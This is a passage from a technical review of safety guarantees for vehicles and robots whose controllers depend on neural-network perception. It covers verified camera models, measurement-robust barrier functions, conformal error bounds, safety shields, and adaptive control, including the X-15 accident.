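| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
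| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of the original approach, which pooled all the images. TaxiNet's overall accuracy implies that about 43% of the images were bright. If the lighting stayed the same throughout each run, the average chance of failure would therefore be about 33%, close to the pooled figure of 31%. But the pooled figure greatly overstates the risk on a bright day and greatly understates it on a dark one. An operator who relied on it would miss the simplest precaution, using the system only in good light.

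Engineers often don't know in advance how the lighting will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the aircraft's probable position and heading that has two properties. From any starting point that satisfies φ, every scenario must fail with a probability of at most ε, and the runs that survive must satisfy φ again at the end. The chance of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

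1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright scenarios alone, they proved this with ε = 1%, so the bound for ten scenarios is about 10%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the smallest ε they report is 30.6%, so the bound for ten scenarios is 97%.

Within each scenario, the modelled errors are still independent from one image to the next, so the model does not cover glare that lasts half a second. Adding more lighting categories would help only if they captured whatever makes errors persist. Testers can check for the remaining dependence with labelled video. If 10% of estimates are wrong and the errors are independent, 1% of consecutive pairs should contain two errors. A much higher share would mean that the probability of an error in the model should depend on earlier errors, as it does in the chain of missed detections.

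### Learned models of the camera

A confusion matrix works for 15 states but becomes impractical when it must capture small differences in many variables, because every state needs its own images. A *generative model* learns to produce an image for any state, including states between those in its training data. Engineers can connect its output to the perception network and verify the two as one network, as in the competition problem described earlier.

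Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for another taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on 10,000 flight simulator pictures, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces images while a second tries to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers for variation between pictures taken in the same state, so the verifier had to consider four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The verifier proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre for every image the generator can produce.

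To check how well these images matched the originals, the researchers searched for the generator's closest possible match to each training image. This can reveal kinds of image that the generator failed to learn, but not kinds missing from the data, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway.

The extra inputs of a GAN have no physical meaning, so engineers cannot tell which range of values corresponds to the weather they expect. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that verifiers must therefore allow for far more images than the camera would ever take. Their model has no extra inputs and produces one image for each state. Training penalises the model when its image leads the controller to a different command than the real image does, and gives priority to the pixels that affect the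 command most.

In a simulation of a car braking for a stopped vehicle, the average error in the braking command was 0.025 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.123 for a GAN. The calculated range of safety margins was also about a quarter as wide as with the GAN. When the researchers allowed brake strength to vary as well as starting distance and speed, the verifier had reached no conclusion for 56% of the starting conditions after 800 seconds.

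The drawback of this precision is that a single image cannot represent both sunshine and fog. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps some variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting. A verifier can then check every image within a stated range of conditions. The conditions can change freely from one image to the next, so the result holds whether or not errors persist. The method avoids the taxiing study's independence assumption, but it does not give a probability of failure.

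Their main test also used a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and the controller receives the exact speed and decides 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell is "safe" in the table if they proved that the car stops in time from every state in it, and "unsafe" if they found at least one failure.

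| Camera model | Verifier | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new verifier resolved every cell for the greyscale GAN, mainly by working backwards from collisions as well as forwards from the starting states. For the colour model, it left 1,825 cells unresolved, including 1,822 that it had not yet analyzed. The colour model has 29,000 parameters and reproduced unseen images more accurately than an earlier colour GAN with 3.86 million parameters, which was too large to verify in the memory of one high-end graphics processor.

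The perception network also had to be easy to verify. The colour results use a smaller network with an average distance error of 0.38 m, although a larger one with an error of 0.17 m was available. In ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and 10 with the larger. Engineers may therefore have to accept a less accurate network to get a more complete proof.

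Both newer camera models were trained on simulated images, and both papers acknowledge that their proofs apply only to the learned model. Geng and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to the real system by statistically bounding how far its path can deviate from the model's. For a failure probability of 1%, conformal prediction could provide such a bound from the largest deviation in each of at least 99 real runs. The combined guarantee would be probabilistic and would hold only in conditions like those of the test runs.

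## Controllers designed to tolerate perception error

Once engineers have a bound on the perception error, they can build it into the controller. Each command must then be safe in every state within that bound of the estimate, not only in the estimated state.

Suppose the braking car measures its speed as 20 m/s and its distance to the lorry as 50 m, and the distance may be wrong by up to 2 m. The barrier-function filter with α = 1 per second limits the command to −5 + 5h/v, so the measured margin h of 10 m requires braking at 2.5 m/s². But the real distance may be only 48 m, which leaves a margin of 8 m, so the filter should require 3 m/s². With this correction, full braking starts at a measured 42 m instead of 40 m. If the speed may also be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the worst case is 48 m at 20.5 m/s, and the required braking rises to 3.5 m/s².

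### The measurement-robust condition

The worst case is easy to find here because a shorter distance and a higher speed are always more dangerous. For a robot that cannot tell which side an obstacle is on, the most dangerous state depends on the command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that checking a command against every possible state can be difficult. They use a simpler and stricter condition:

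dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −αh.

The controller calculates h and dh/dt from the estimated state, and ε is the largest possible error. The three constants limit how much a quantity can change per unit of error in the state:

- L₁ applies to the part of dh/dt that does not depend on the command, which is −v for the car.
- L₂ applies to αh, the permitted rate of decrease.
- L₃ applies to the effect of each unit of command, which is −v/5 for the car. The condition multiplies it by |u| because a strong command magnifies any mistake about its effect.

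If only the car's distance is uncertain, L₁ and L₃ are 0 and L₂ is 1 per second. The condition then subtracts 2 m/s from dh/dt, which again gives 3 m/s² of braking. If the speed is uncertain too, the condition becomes much stricter than necessary. For a car with a top speed of 30 m/s, travelling at 20 m/s, it requires full braking once the measured distance falls to 57 m, while the exact worst case requires it only from 44 m. The condition is stricter because it adds up the largest possible effect of each term, even if no single state produces all of them. The advantage is that a computer can quickly solve the resulting optimization problem at every decision.

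A stricter condition is also more likely to leave the filter without a permitted command. Suppose the car's true margin is 3 m, but the estimated distance is 2 m too low. The estimated margin is then 1 m, and subtracting the 2 m allowance gives −1 m, which would require more than full braking. Because the error can count twice, once in the estimate and once in the allowance, a permitted command is guaranteed only when the true margin is at least 4 m. Full braking would still keep this car safe, but other systems may have no such fallback.

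Dean and colleagues derive a general formula for the largest tolerable error in each state, with the same factor of two. Engineers can use it to decide where to collect training images. In the paper's error model, part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images from nearby states. Where that part dominates, a state that can tolerate only half as much error needs about four times as many images. The formula assumes that actuators have no limits, so engineers must check separately that the brakes are strong enough.

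Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured angle, the standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 images estimated the position and angle from a virtual camera. The largest error in that run was 0.201, just over the 0.2 that the robust filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run. The researchers also estimated the three constants from a grid of sampled states, which can miss steeper changes between the samples.

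Engineers often let the filter violate the condition slightly, at a high penalty, so that the optimization always has a solution. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed filter may not keep the system safe. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the original condition as protection against static, bounded errors. The next section covers bounds that change during operation.

### From an error bound to a failure probability

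As with reachable sets, an error bound that holds for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ limits the probability of failure to δ, provided the controller is safe whenever the bound holds. The guarantee requires all of the following:

- The bound holds throughout the run, including the moments between measurements.
- The calibration runs are exchangeable with the new run.
- The system starts in a state from which the robust controller can keep it safe.
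- For every estimate that can occur, the actuators can deliver a command that is safe despite the error.
- The model of the plant is correct, or the controller also allows for errors in it.

The second requirement is circular, because the bound changes how the car drives, which may change the perception errors. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a calibration method for object detection that remains valid when a robot visits different states.

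Perception alone can cause the fourth requirement to fail. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) train a controller and a barrier function together, using a statistical model that turns each estimate into a set of likely true states. Training can fail if the perception module gives the same estimate for very different states, such as an empty foggy road and one with a lorry. The method then lists the estimates that caused the problem, so engineers can see where to improve the perception module.

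Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) were early to combine a conformal bound with the measurement-robust condition, in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*. They calibrated the bound at fixed states instead of over whole runs. For each point on a grid of states, they collected many noisy measurements and calculated a conformal bound. They then took the largest of these bounds and added an allowance for states between grid points. The final bound does not depend on how often the controller visits each state, but calculating it requires a simulator or another way to repeat measurements at exactly the same state.

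In a simulation, a small car drove for 30 seconds through a corridor 1.5 m wide while a neural network estimated its position from 64 noisy laser readings. Calibration with 12,500 measurements gave an error bound of 0.34 m that held with 75% probability, and the controller used a total allowance of 0.35 m. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs with this controller and in 16 of 100 with a standard barrier function.

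The proven guarantee is far weaker than that result. It gives a 75% probability of safety until the next measurement, and 0.75ᵐ over m intervals. The remaining 0.01 m of allowance covers about 7 milliseconds of movement at top speed, so a run contains more than 4,000 intervals and the guaranteed probability of safety is practically zero. To guarantee 95% safety over the run with intervals of this length, the chance of exceeding the error bound would have to be about 1 in 83,000 per interval, which would require about 83,000 measurements at every grid point. A larger allowance would mean fewer intervals, but 0.35 m on each side already leaves the car only 0.8 m of the corridor.

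### A guarantee for the whole run under partial observation

Sensors often do not measure the whole state. A camera may give the car's distance from the lorry but not its speed. If each distance may be wrong by 2 m, a speed calculated from two measurements 0.1 seconds apart may be wrong by 40 m/s. Engineers therefore use an *estimator*, which predicts the state from past commands and corrects the prediction a little with each measurement.

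Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, calibrate the error of such an estimator over whole runs. They calculate a conformal bound from the largest error in each run and add an allowance for error growth between measurements. They then apply Hamilton–Jacobi analysis to the estimated state instead of the true one, enlarging every obstacle by the error bound and treating the estimator's corrections as disturbances that an opponent chooses.

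This analysis accounts for the actuators' limits. Wherever the resulting function is non-negative and smooth, the filter has at least one permitted command. The true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ if it starts safe, the estimate starts inside the computed safe set, and the filter always applies a permitted command. Relaxing the filter's condition removes this guarantee.

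Jahanshahi and Chen tested their method on a simulated object that had to steer between round obstacles for five seconds. The sensors measured its position with an error of up to 0.1 in each direction, but did not measure its velocity. Using 500 calibration runs, they obtained an error bound of 0.0742 for a failure probability of 5%. Because the error bound affects the filter, their method repeats the calibration until the bound stops changing. Repeating it made no difference in this example, because each command changes the true and estimated velocities equally and so leaves the error unchanged. With a camera, however, the errors usually depend on where the controller takes the vehicle.

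The paper reports that observed safety exceeded 95%, but gives no exact rate. The example also does not quite meet the theorem's assumptions. Its allowance for error growth between measurements is based on a maximum rate of 0.0146 per second, but the disturbances alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second in each direction. The effect is small over the 0.02 seconds between measurements.

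*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) applies a similar method to errors in the model of the plant. It calibrates a bound on the largest model error in a run and tightens the barrier condition accordingly. For the car at 20 m/s, brakes that deliver 0.5 m/s² less than predicted make h fall 2 m/s faster, which requires the same extra margin as a 2 m error in distance. If a controller allows for both kinds of error and each bound fails in at most 1% of runs, the union bound limits the failure probability to 2%.

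### Stochastic barrier functions

The methods above need a bound that the error rarely exceeds, and they treat every error within it as equally likely. A *stochastic barrier function* uses the average effect of the errors instead. It assigns each state a number B with three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

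The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

B(start) + cT.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) proves this bound using Ville's inequality. The proof adds c to B for every remaining step. This total starts at B(start) + cT, never becomes negative and does not rise on average, like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. A gambler who starts with £1.60 has at most a 0.16% chance of ever reaching £1,000, because a higher chance would make the average final sum larger than £1.60.

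For the car, suppose engineers plan stops at 4 m/s² although the brakes can deliver 5 m/s². The margin is h = d − v²/8, and they can choose B = e^(−h), with h in metres. B is 1 when the margin is 0, and 0.001 when it is 6.9 m. Braking at exactly 4 m/s² keeps the margin constant. Suppose perception errors make the braking vary slightly, so the margin changes randomly with a standard deviation of 4.5 cm per step. At 6.9 m, B rises by about 0.000001 per step on average, because a fall in the margin raises B slightly more than an equal rise lowers it. At smaller margins B is larger and would rise faster, so the controller must brake slightly harder there to regain about a millimetre per step.

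Over 600 steps, or one minute, the probability of failure is at most

0.001 + 0.000001 × 600 = 0.0016.

For the 50 steps of a five-second stop, the bound is 0.00105. For an hour of such driving, it is 0.037.

If c were 0, the bound would hold for unlimited time. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, explain that requiring c = 0 is often too strict, and that no such function exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes. For continuous time, they replace the constant limit on the average rise, c, with c − aB, which depends on the state. If a is at least c, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − B(start))e^(−cT). With B(start) = 0.001 and cT = 1, this gives 63%, while the simpler formula gives more than 100%.

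Santoyo and colleagues search for the barrier function B and the controller among polynomials, and prove that an expression is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Searching for a controller is harder in discrete time, so *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) uses linear barrier functions on only part of the state space in that case.

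This approach requires knowing how likely errors of each size are in each state, which is more information than a conformal bound needs. Santoyo and colleagues' controllers also receive the exact state, so engineers must convert perception errors into random variation in the plant's motion. The limit c must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the run. If glare causes the same overestimate for half a second, B may rise much faster than c allows, and the bound no longer applies unless the model's state includes the glare.

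### Shields that allow for several possible states

Shields for systems with finitely many states can use conformal prediction too. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception module outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. In the earlier model with cells, a car at speed 3 may keep its speed with six free cells ahead but not with five. If the set contains both of these states, the shield permits only braking.

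A shield can leave a taxiing aircraft stuck with no permitted action, because the set of possible states can include one that requires a left turn and another that requires a right turn. A braking car avoids this problem because it always has one action that suits every distance. In simulations of a small robot on a taxiway, raising the probability that the set included the true state led to fewer failures but more stuck runs.

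Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for perfect perception. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ and the system never gets stuck, the probability of failure over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 10%, the strictest value they tested, the bound is 88% for 20 steps. They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work because the shield changes which states the robot visits, so those states are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data.

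Scarbro and Mangal avoid that problem by estimating the probability of each output separately for each true state. Their most rigorous shield also remembers past outputs. It keeps a range for the probability of each state and updates the range after every observation. One of their examples has two states, which could stand for an aircraft left or right of the centreline. Suppose the probability of "left" is between 40% and 60%, and the network outputs "left" in 70–90% of cases when that is true and in 20–40% when it is not. After the output "left", the lowest possible probability is

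0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and the highest is 87%. If turning right is acceptable only on the left of the line, a shield that requires 60% certainty blocks the turn.

### Promised and observed failure rates

The table compares the guarantees with test results. The last two rows come from Scarbro and Mangal's simulations, which used different perception data for each shield. Both rows show the setting with the fewest failures.

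| Design | Length of run | Guaranteed limit on failures | Observed failures | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 30 s | Practically 100% | 7% | – |
| Jahanshahi and Chen | 5 s | 5% | Below 5% | – |
| Conformal shield | 20 steps | None | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| Scarbro and Mangal's most rigorous shield | 20 steps | 64% at best | 25.5% | 21.5% |

Observed failures can be much rarer than the guarantee allows, mainly because an error that exceeds its bound seldom causes an accident. However, the observed rates apply only to the simulated conditions. The conformal shield's low failure rate is also misleading, because only 2% of its runs finished safely. On the same perception data, Scarbro and Mangal's most rigorous shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%, while the other 22% finished safely.

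Designers can choose a less cautious setting. When Scarbro and Mangal chose the setting that let the most runs finish safely, the conformal shield completed 25% of its runs, but nearly all the others ended in failure. A simpler shield, which tracked a single probability for each state instead of a range, completed 38%.

Caution and performance barely conflict when perception is good. In a task where a controller balances a pole on a cart, each observation nearly identifies the true state, and every shield tested completed about 97–99% of runs without getting stuck.

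## Adaptive control under sensor error

The controllers in the previous section rely on an error bound and a model of the plant that engineers set before the car drives. The model can become wrong if the brakes wear out, and the error bound can become wrong in a kind of fog that was missing from the camera's training data. *Adaptive control* uses new measurements to change the controller during operation, so a sensor error affects the controller's settings as well as its next command.

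### Raising the gain until the deviation shrinks

Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, such as the car's speed from the speed planned for that moment. Suppose that

dx/dt = ax + u,

where u is the command and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, a deviation grows by itself. The command u = −kx gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so any *gain* k larger than a makes the deviation shrink. Engineers who do not know a can let the controller raise k for as long as a deviation remains:

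dk/dt = γx².

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. The proof that this works uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is never negative and never increases, like the energy of a system with friction:

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Here k* is any number larger than a. It appears only in the proof, so the controller does not need it. Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x².

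The unknown gain error cancels, and V falls whenever x is not 0. V cannot fall below 0, so the total of x² over all time is finite, and x goes to 0.

The controller never determines the value of a. Suppose a and γ are both 1 and k starts at 0. If x starts at 1, k settles at 2.41, and if x starts at 2, k settles at 3.24. Both gains are large enough, but neither equals a.

The proof also gives little information about how the deviation behaves before it vanishes. A deviation that starts at 1 grows to 1.41 if a = 1, and to about 10 if a = 10, before the gain is large enough to shrink it. A car could hit the lorry during that time, even though its deviation would eventually have vanished.

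### How noise drives the gain up

Now suppose the controller receives y = x + w, where w is the sensor error. It applies u = −ky and dk/dt = γy². Because y² is never negative, k never falls, and it rises whenever the reading y differs from 0, even if the true deviation x is 0.

If w has a typical size of 0.1 and fluctuates too fast for the plant to follow, k grows by about 0.01 per second. A constant error also raises k, but more and more slowly. The controller pushes x toward −w, where the reading would be 0, but the plant keeps drifting away from that point. Holding x there takes a steady command, which requires a nonzero reading.

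A large gain is harmless in the equations but can destabilize a real system, because a real controller acts only at intervals. With ten actions a second and a = 1, a gain above about 20 makes each correction overshoot by more than the deviation it was meant to remove. The fast noise described above would push k from 2.41 past this limit in less than half an hour. The oscillations would then grow, which would make k grow even faster.

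Engineers have three standard repairs, each of which weakens the original guarantee in a different way.

A *dead zone* limits adaptation by letting k grow only when |y| exceeds a limit D. Suppose sensor errors never exceed 0.1 and D is 0.25. Once k reaches 3, such errors can hold x at most 0.15 from the target, so the reading stays within 0.25 and k stops growing. D must be more than twice the largest error, because a false reading can pull x almost as far as the largest error to one side just before the error changes sign. With the dead zone, x ends up within D plus the largest sensor error of the target, or 0.35 here, instead of going to zero. If glare causes larger errors than the designer allowed for, k can start growing again.

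*Leakage* makes the gain decay:

dk/dt = γy² − σk.

This keeps k finite for any bounded sensor error, and the designer does not need to know the bound. However, k now decays even with a perfect sensor, until it is too small to stop the deviation from growing. With σ = 0.01 and a = γ = 1, x settles at 0.1 instead of 0.

*Projection* keeps k within fixed limits. If the upper limit is 10, noise eventually pushes k to 10 and holds it there, and sensor errors of up to 0.1 then keep x within about 0.11 of the target. For this guarantee, the designer must know in advance that some gain within the limits is large enough, and if a were 12, none would be.

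### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, which raised its gains until it detected the first signs of instability and then lowered them. On 15 November 1967, this aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

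The adaptive system was one of several causes of the X-15 accident. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the accident began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, which disturbed the guidance and control systems. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) found in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. They also blamed oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface. The original investigators had concluded that Adams confused the roll and yaw indications and turned the aircraft sideways at the start of re-entry.

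The accident is therefore weak evidence against adaptation itself, but it shows that a fault outside the controller can affect the adaptive system and the pilot's instruments at the same time, so neither reliably corrects the other. NASA later borrowed ideas from the X-15's design for an adaptive control system on its Space Launch System rocket.

### Dynamics missing from the model

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) raised a broader challenge in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, which appeared in a journal in 1985. *Unmodelled dynamics* are parts of the plant's behaviour that the designer's equations leave out, such as the bending of a wing or the lag of a hydraulic brake. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive algorithms stable, but the proofs assumed that engineers knew roughly how directly the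 command affects the output, which they rarely know at high frequencies.

The researchers simulated a plant that a designer would treat as having a single smooth response lasting a few seconds. They added a second response that settles in a fraction of a second and left it out of the controller's design. They then varied the command and added a disturbance to the measured output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
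|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| Constant 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| Constant 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, but a gain drifts until the system becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output settles for a long time with an error, then the system becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the extra response delays the output by half a cycle, so corrections increase the error. Even if designers avoid commands at this frequency, disturbances at the same frequency may still occur.

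The other failures have the same cause as the growing gain in the scalar example. The adaptive law multiplies two signals that both contain the disturbance and adds up the product over time. If the disturbance is sinusoidal, the product contains a sin² term, which averages one half, so the total keeps growing. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long, but it still becomes unstable. A test flight can therefore look perfect because it ends before the gains have drifted far enough to cause trouble.

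They concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs", though this applied to algorithms without safeguards against drift. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, later used a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. The proof covers plants with linear equations that do not change over time, and assumes sensors that measure every state variable.

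### Bounding the error from the first moment

*L1 adaptive control*, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed in the 2000s, limits the error during adaptation as well as at the end. The controller runs a prediction x̂ beside the real plant, using an estimate â of the unknown constant:

dx̂/dt = âx + u − m(x̂ − x), dâ/dt = −Γ(x̂ − x)x.

Here m is a positive constant, and projection keeps â within the known range of a. If the prediction starts at the true state, a Lyapunov function like the earlier one shows that the prediction error never exceeds the width of that range divided by √Γ. For example, if a lies between −2 and 2 and Γ is 10,000, the error stays within 4/100 = 0.04, even in the first second.

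Such fast adaptation would normally produce abrupt actuator commands. The controller therefore passes the part of the command that depends on â through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. If the filter is fast enough for the range of a, the real state stays close to that of an ideal system in which the controller knows a and uses the same filter. Some control theorists object that, with very fast adaptation, the controller behaves almost like a conventional one with fixed settings.

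The limit of 0.04 assumes exact measurements. The filter removes much of the rapid sensor noise, but it does not remove slow errors, such as a camera overestimating the distance by 2 m for several seconds.

### Staying safe for every value that fits the data

*Adaptive barrier functions* deal with the unknown constant more directly. The controller keeps a set Θ of all the parameter values that are consistent with the measurements so far, and permits a command only if it satisfies the barrier condition for every value θ in that set:

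dh/dt ≥ −αh for every θ in Θ.

Suppose worn brakes deliver only a fraction θ of the braking that the controller commands, and engineers know that θ lies between 0.6 and 1. Full braking may then be as weak as 3 m/s², so at 20 m/s the car must allow 67 m to stop. While the lorry is still far away, the controller commands braking of 2 m/s² for one second, which should reduce the speed by 2θ m/s. The measured fall is 1.8 m/s, and each of the two speed readings may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, so the true fall is between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s. Therefore θ is at least 0.8, full braking delivers at least 4 m/s², and the car needs to allow only 50 m to stop.

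The car was safe throughout because its controller allowed for the worst value of θ until the data ruled that value out. But if each speed reading could be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the same test would not rule out any values. If an error exceeded its stated limit, the controller might discard the true value of θ and lose the guarantee. The set of possible values must also widen again if θ can change, for example because the brakes heat up. The data must also concern the quantity that matters for the stop. Gentle braking, for example, does not test how well the tyres will grip a wet road under full braking.

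### Adjusting the error bound after each miss

Parameter sets require a hard limit on sensor error. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adapts the error bound itself. Unlike fixed conformal bounds, it does not require exchangeability. It starts from a target miss rate α and keeps a working rate α(t). At each step, the bound is the value that a fraction 1 − α(t) of past errors did not exceed. A *miss* is an error larger than the bound, and after each step

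α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 or 0 and γ is now the step size of this update. A miss lowers the working rate and so usually enlarges the bound, while each step without a miss lets the bound shrink a little.

Suppose the target, the initial working rate and γ are all 0.01. One miss lowers the working rate from 1% to 0.01%, so in practice the bound becomes the largest error seen so far. A second miss makes the working rate negative, and the method then returns an infinite bound for about 100 steps.

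Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = α + (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT).

The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the example, a minute of 600 steps contains at most 7 misses, regardless of the weather.

The guarantee allows those misses to happen at any time, including all in a row. Suppose the car drives for 100 seconds on a clear road without a miss. The working rate rises to 11%, and the bound shrinks to a value that 11% of past errors exceeded. The car then enters fog, and 42 m from the lorry the camera begins to badly overestimate the distance. The method can miss 12 times in a row before its bound becomes infinite. The car travels 24 m in that time. It starts braking 18 m from the lorry and hits it at about 53 km/h, although the miss rate over the whole drive is only 1.2%.

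An average miss rate is also a weak requirement because a method could miss only 1% of the time by returning an infinite bound 99 times out of 100 and a bound of zero the other time. An adaptive method also needs to find out whether it missed. This is easy when it forecasts a quantity that the car measures a moment later, but if a camera overestimates a distance, the car cannot learn the true distance from that estimate.

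### Counting harm, and tightening the bound

The standard update treats a harmless error and a crash alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They replace the miss in the update with

L = miss × (1 + βc),

where c measures how badly the system violated its safety limit, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity counts. With a target of 10%, γ = 0.01 and β = 10, a harmless miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points and the worst violation lowers it by 10.9.

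The long-run average of L equals α. The controller permits a command only if the predicted safety margin is at least as large as the error bound, so the limit can be violated only when the error exceeds the bound. In the long run, violations therefore occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and their average cost is at most α/β. The proof assumes that a permitted command always exists, even when the error bound is at its maximum, which in practice requires a reliable emergency manoeuvre.

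Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems for 10,000 steps each, using tasks that rewarded leaving the safe set. The table shows how often the mountain car violated its limit.

| Target α | Standard update | Cost-aware update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The improvement is large, and at a target of 10% it worsened the task score by only about 7%. But 0.3% of 10,000 steps is 30 violations. This may be acceptable for a limit on temperature or comfort, where the system can recover, but not for a car, where one violation can be a collision that later safe steps don't offset. The controller in these tests also received the exact state, so the bound covered prediction errors but not sensor errors.

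In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make the bound less conservative. Their method learns separate upper and lower error limits that depend on the state, instead of allowing the same error in both directions, and then adjusts them with the adaptive update. They tested it on a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone flying past an obstacle, with random disturbances to the motion and a target miss rate of 5%.

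A controller that ignored the disturbances never completed the robot's task safely, and completed the drone's in 40–45% of runs. Both adaptive versions, one with symmetric limits and one with separate limits, succeeded in all 100 runs for each vehicle under each of three kinds of disturbance. The robot passed closer to the obstacle with separate limits. Under one kind of disturbance, its smallest clearance from an obstacle of radius 1 was 0.004, compared with 0.013 with symmetric limits. Passing closer makes the route more efficient but leaves less room for anything the model omits. The theorem again limits only the average miss rate, and 100 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3%.

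The state-dependent bounds described earlier still give a guarantee for the whole run if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) simulated a robot that had to keep another robot within its camera's view. It used 450 earlier runs to calibrate a strict bound near the edge of the view and looser ones elsewhere, with permitted failure rates of 1%, 10% and 45%. By the union bound, this guarantees success in at least 44% of runs. The robot succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. Using the strict bound everywhere often left it without a permitted command, and it succeeded in only 73.

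### Widening the allowance for unfamiliar measurements

When conditions are new and the true state stays unknown, neither approach applies directly. *ATOM-CBF* instead enlarges the error allowance whenever a measurement looks unfamiliar. A detector gives each measurement y a score, Unc(y), and the allowance is

ε(y) = φ × Unc(y).

The factor φ is the largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data, excluding measurements with unusual scores. When there are several state variables, the method calculates a factor for each and combines them into one allowance. The allowance ε(y) is proportional to the score, and the controller inserts it into the measurement-robust barrier condition.

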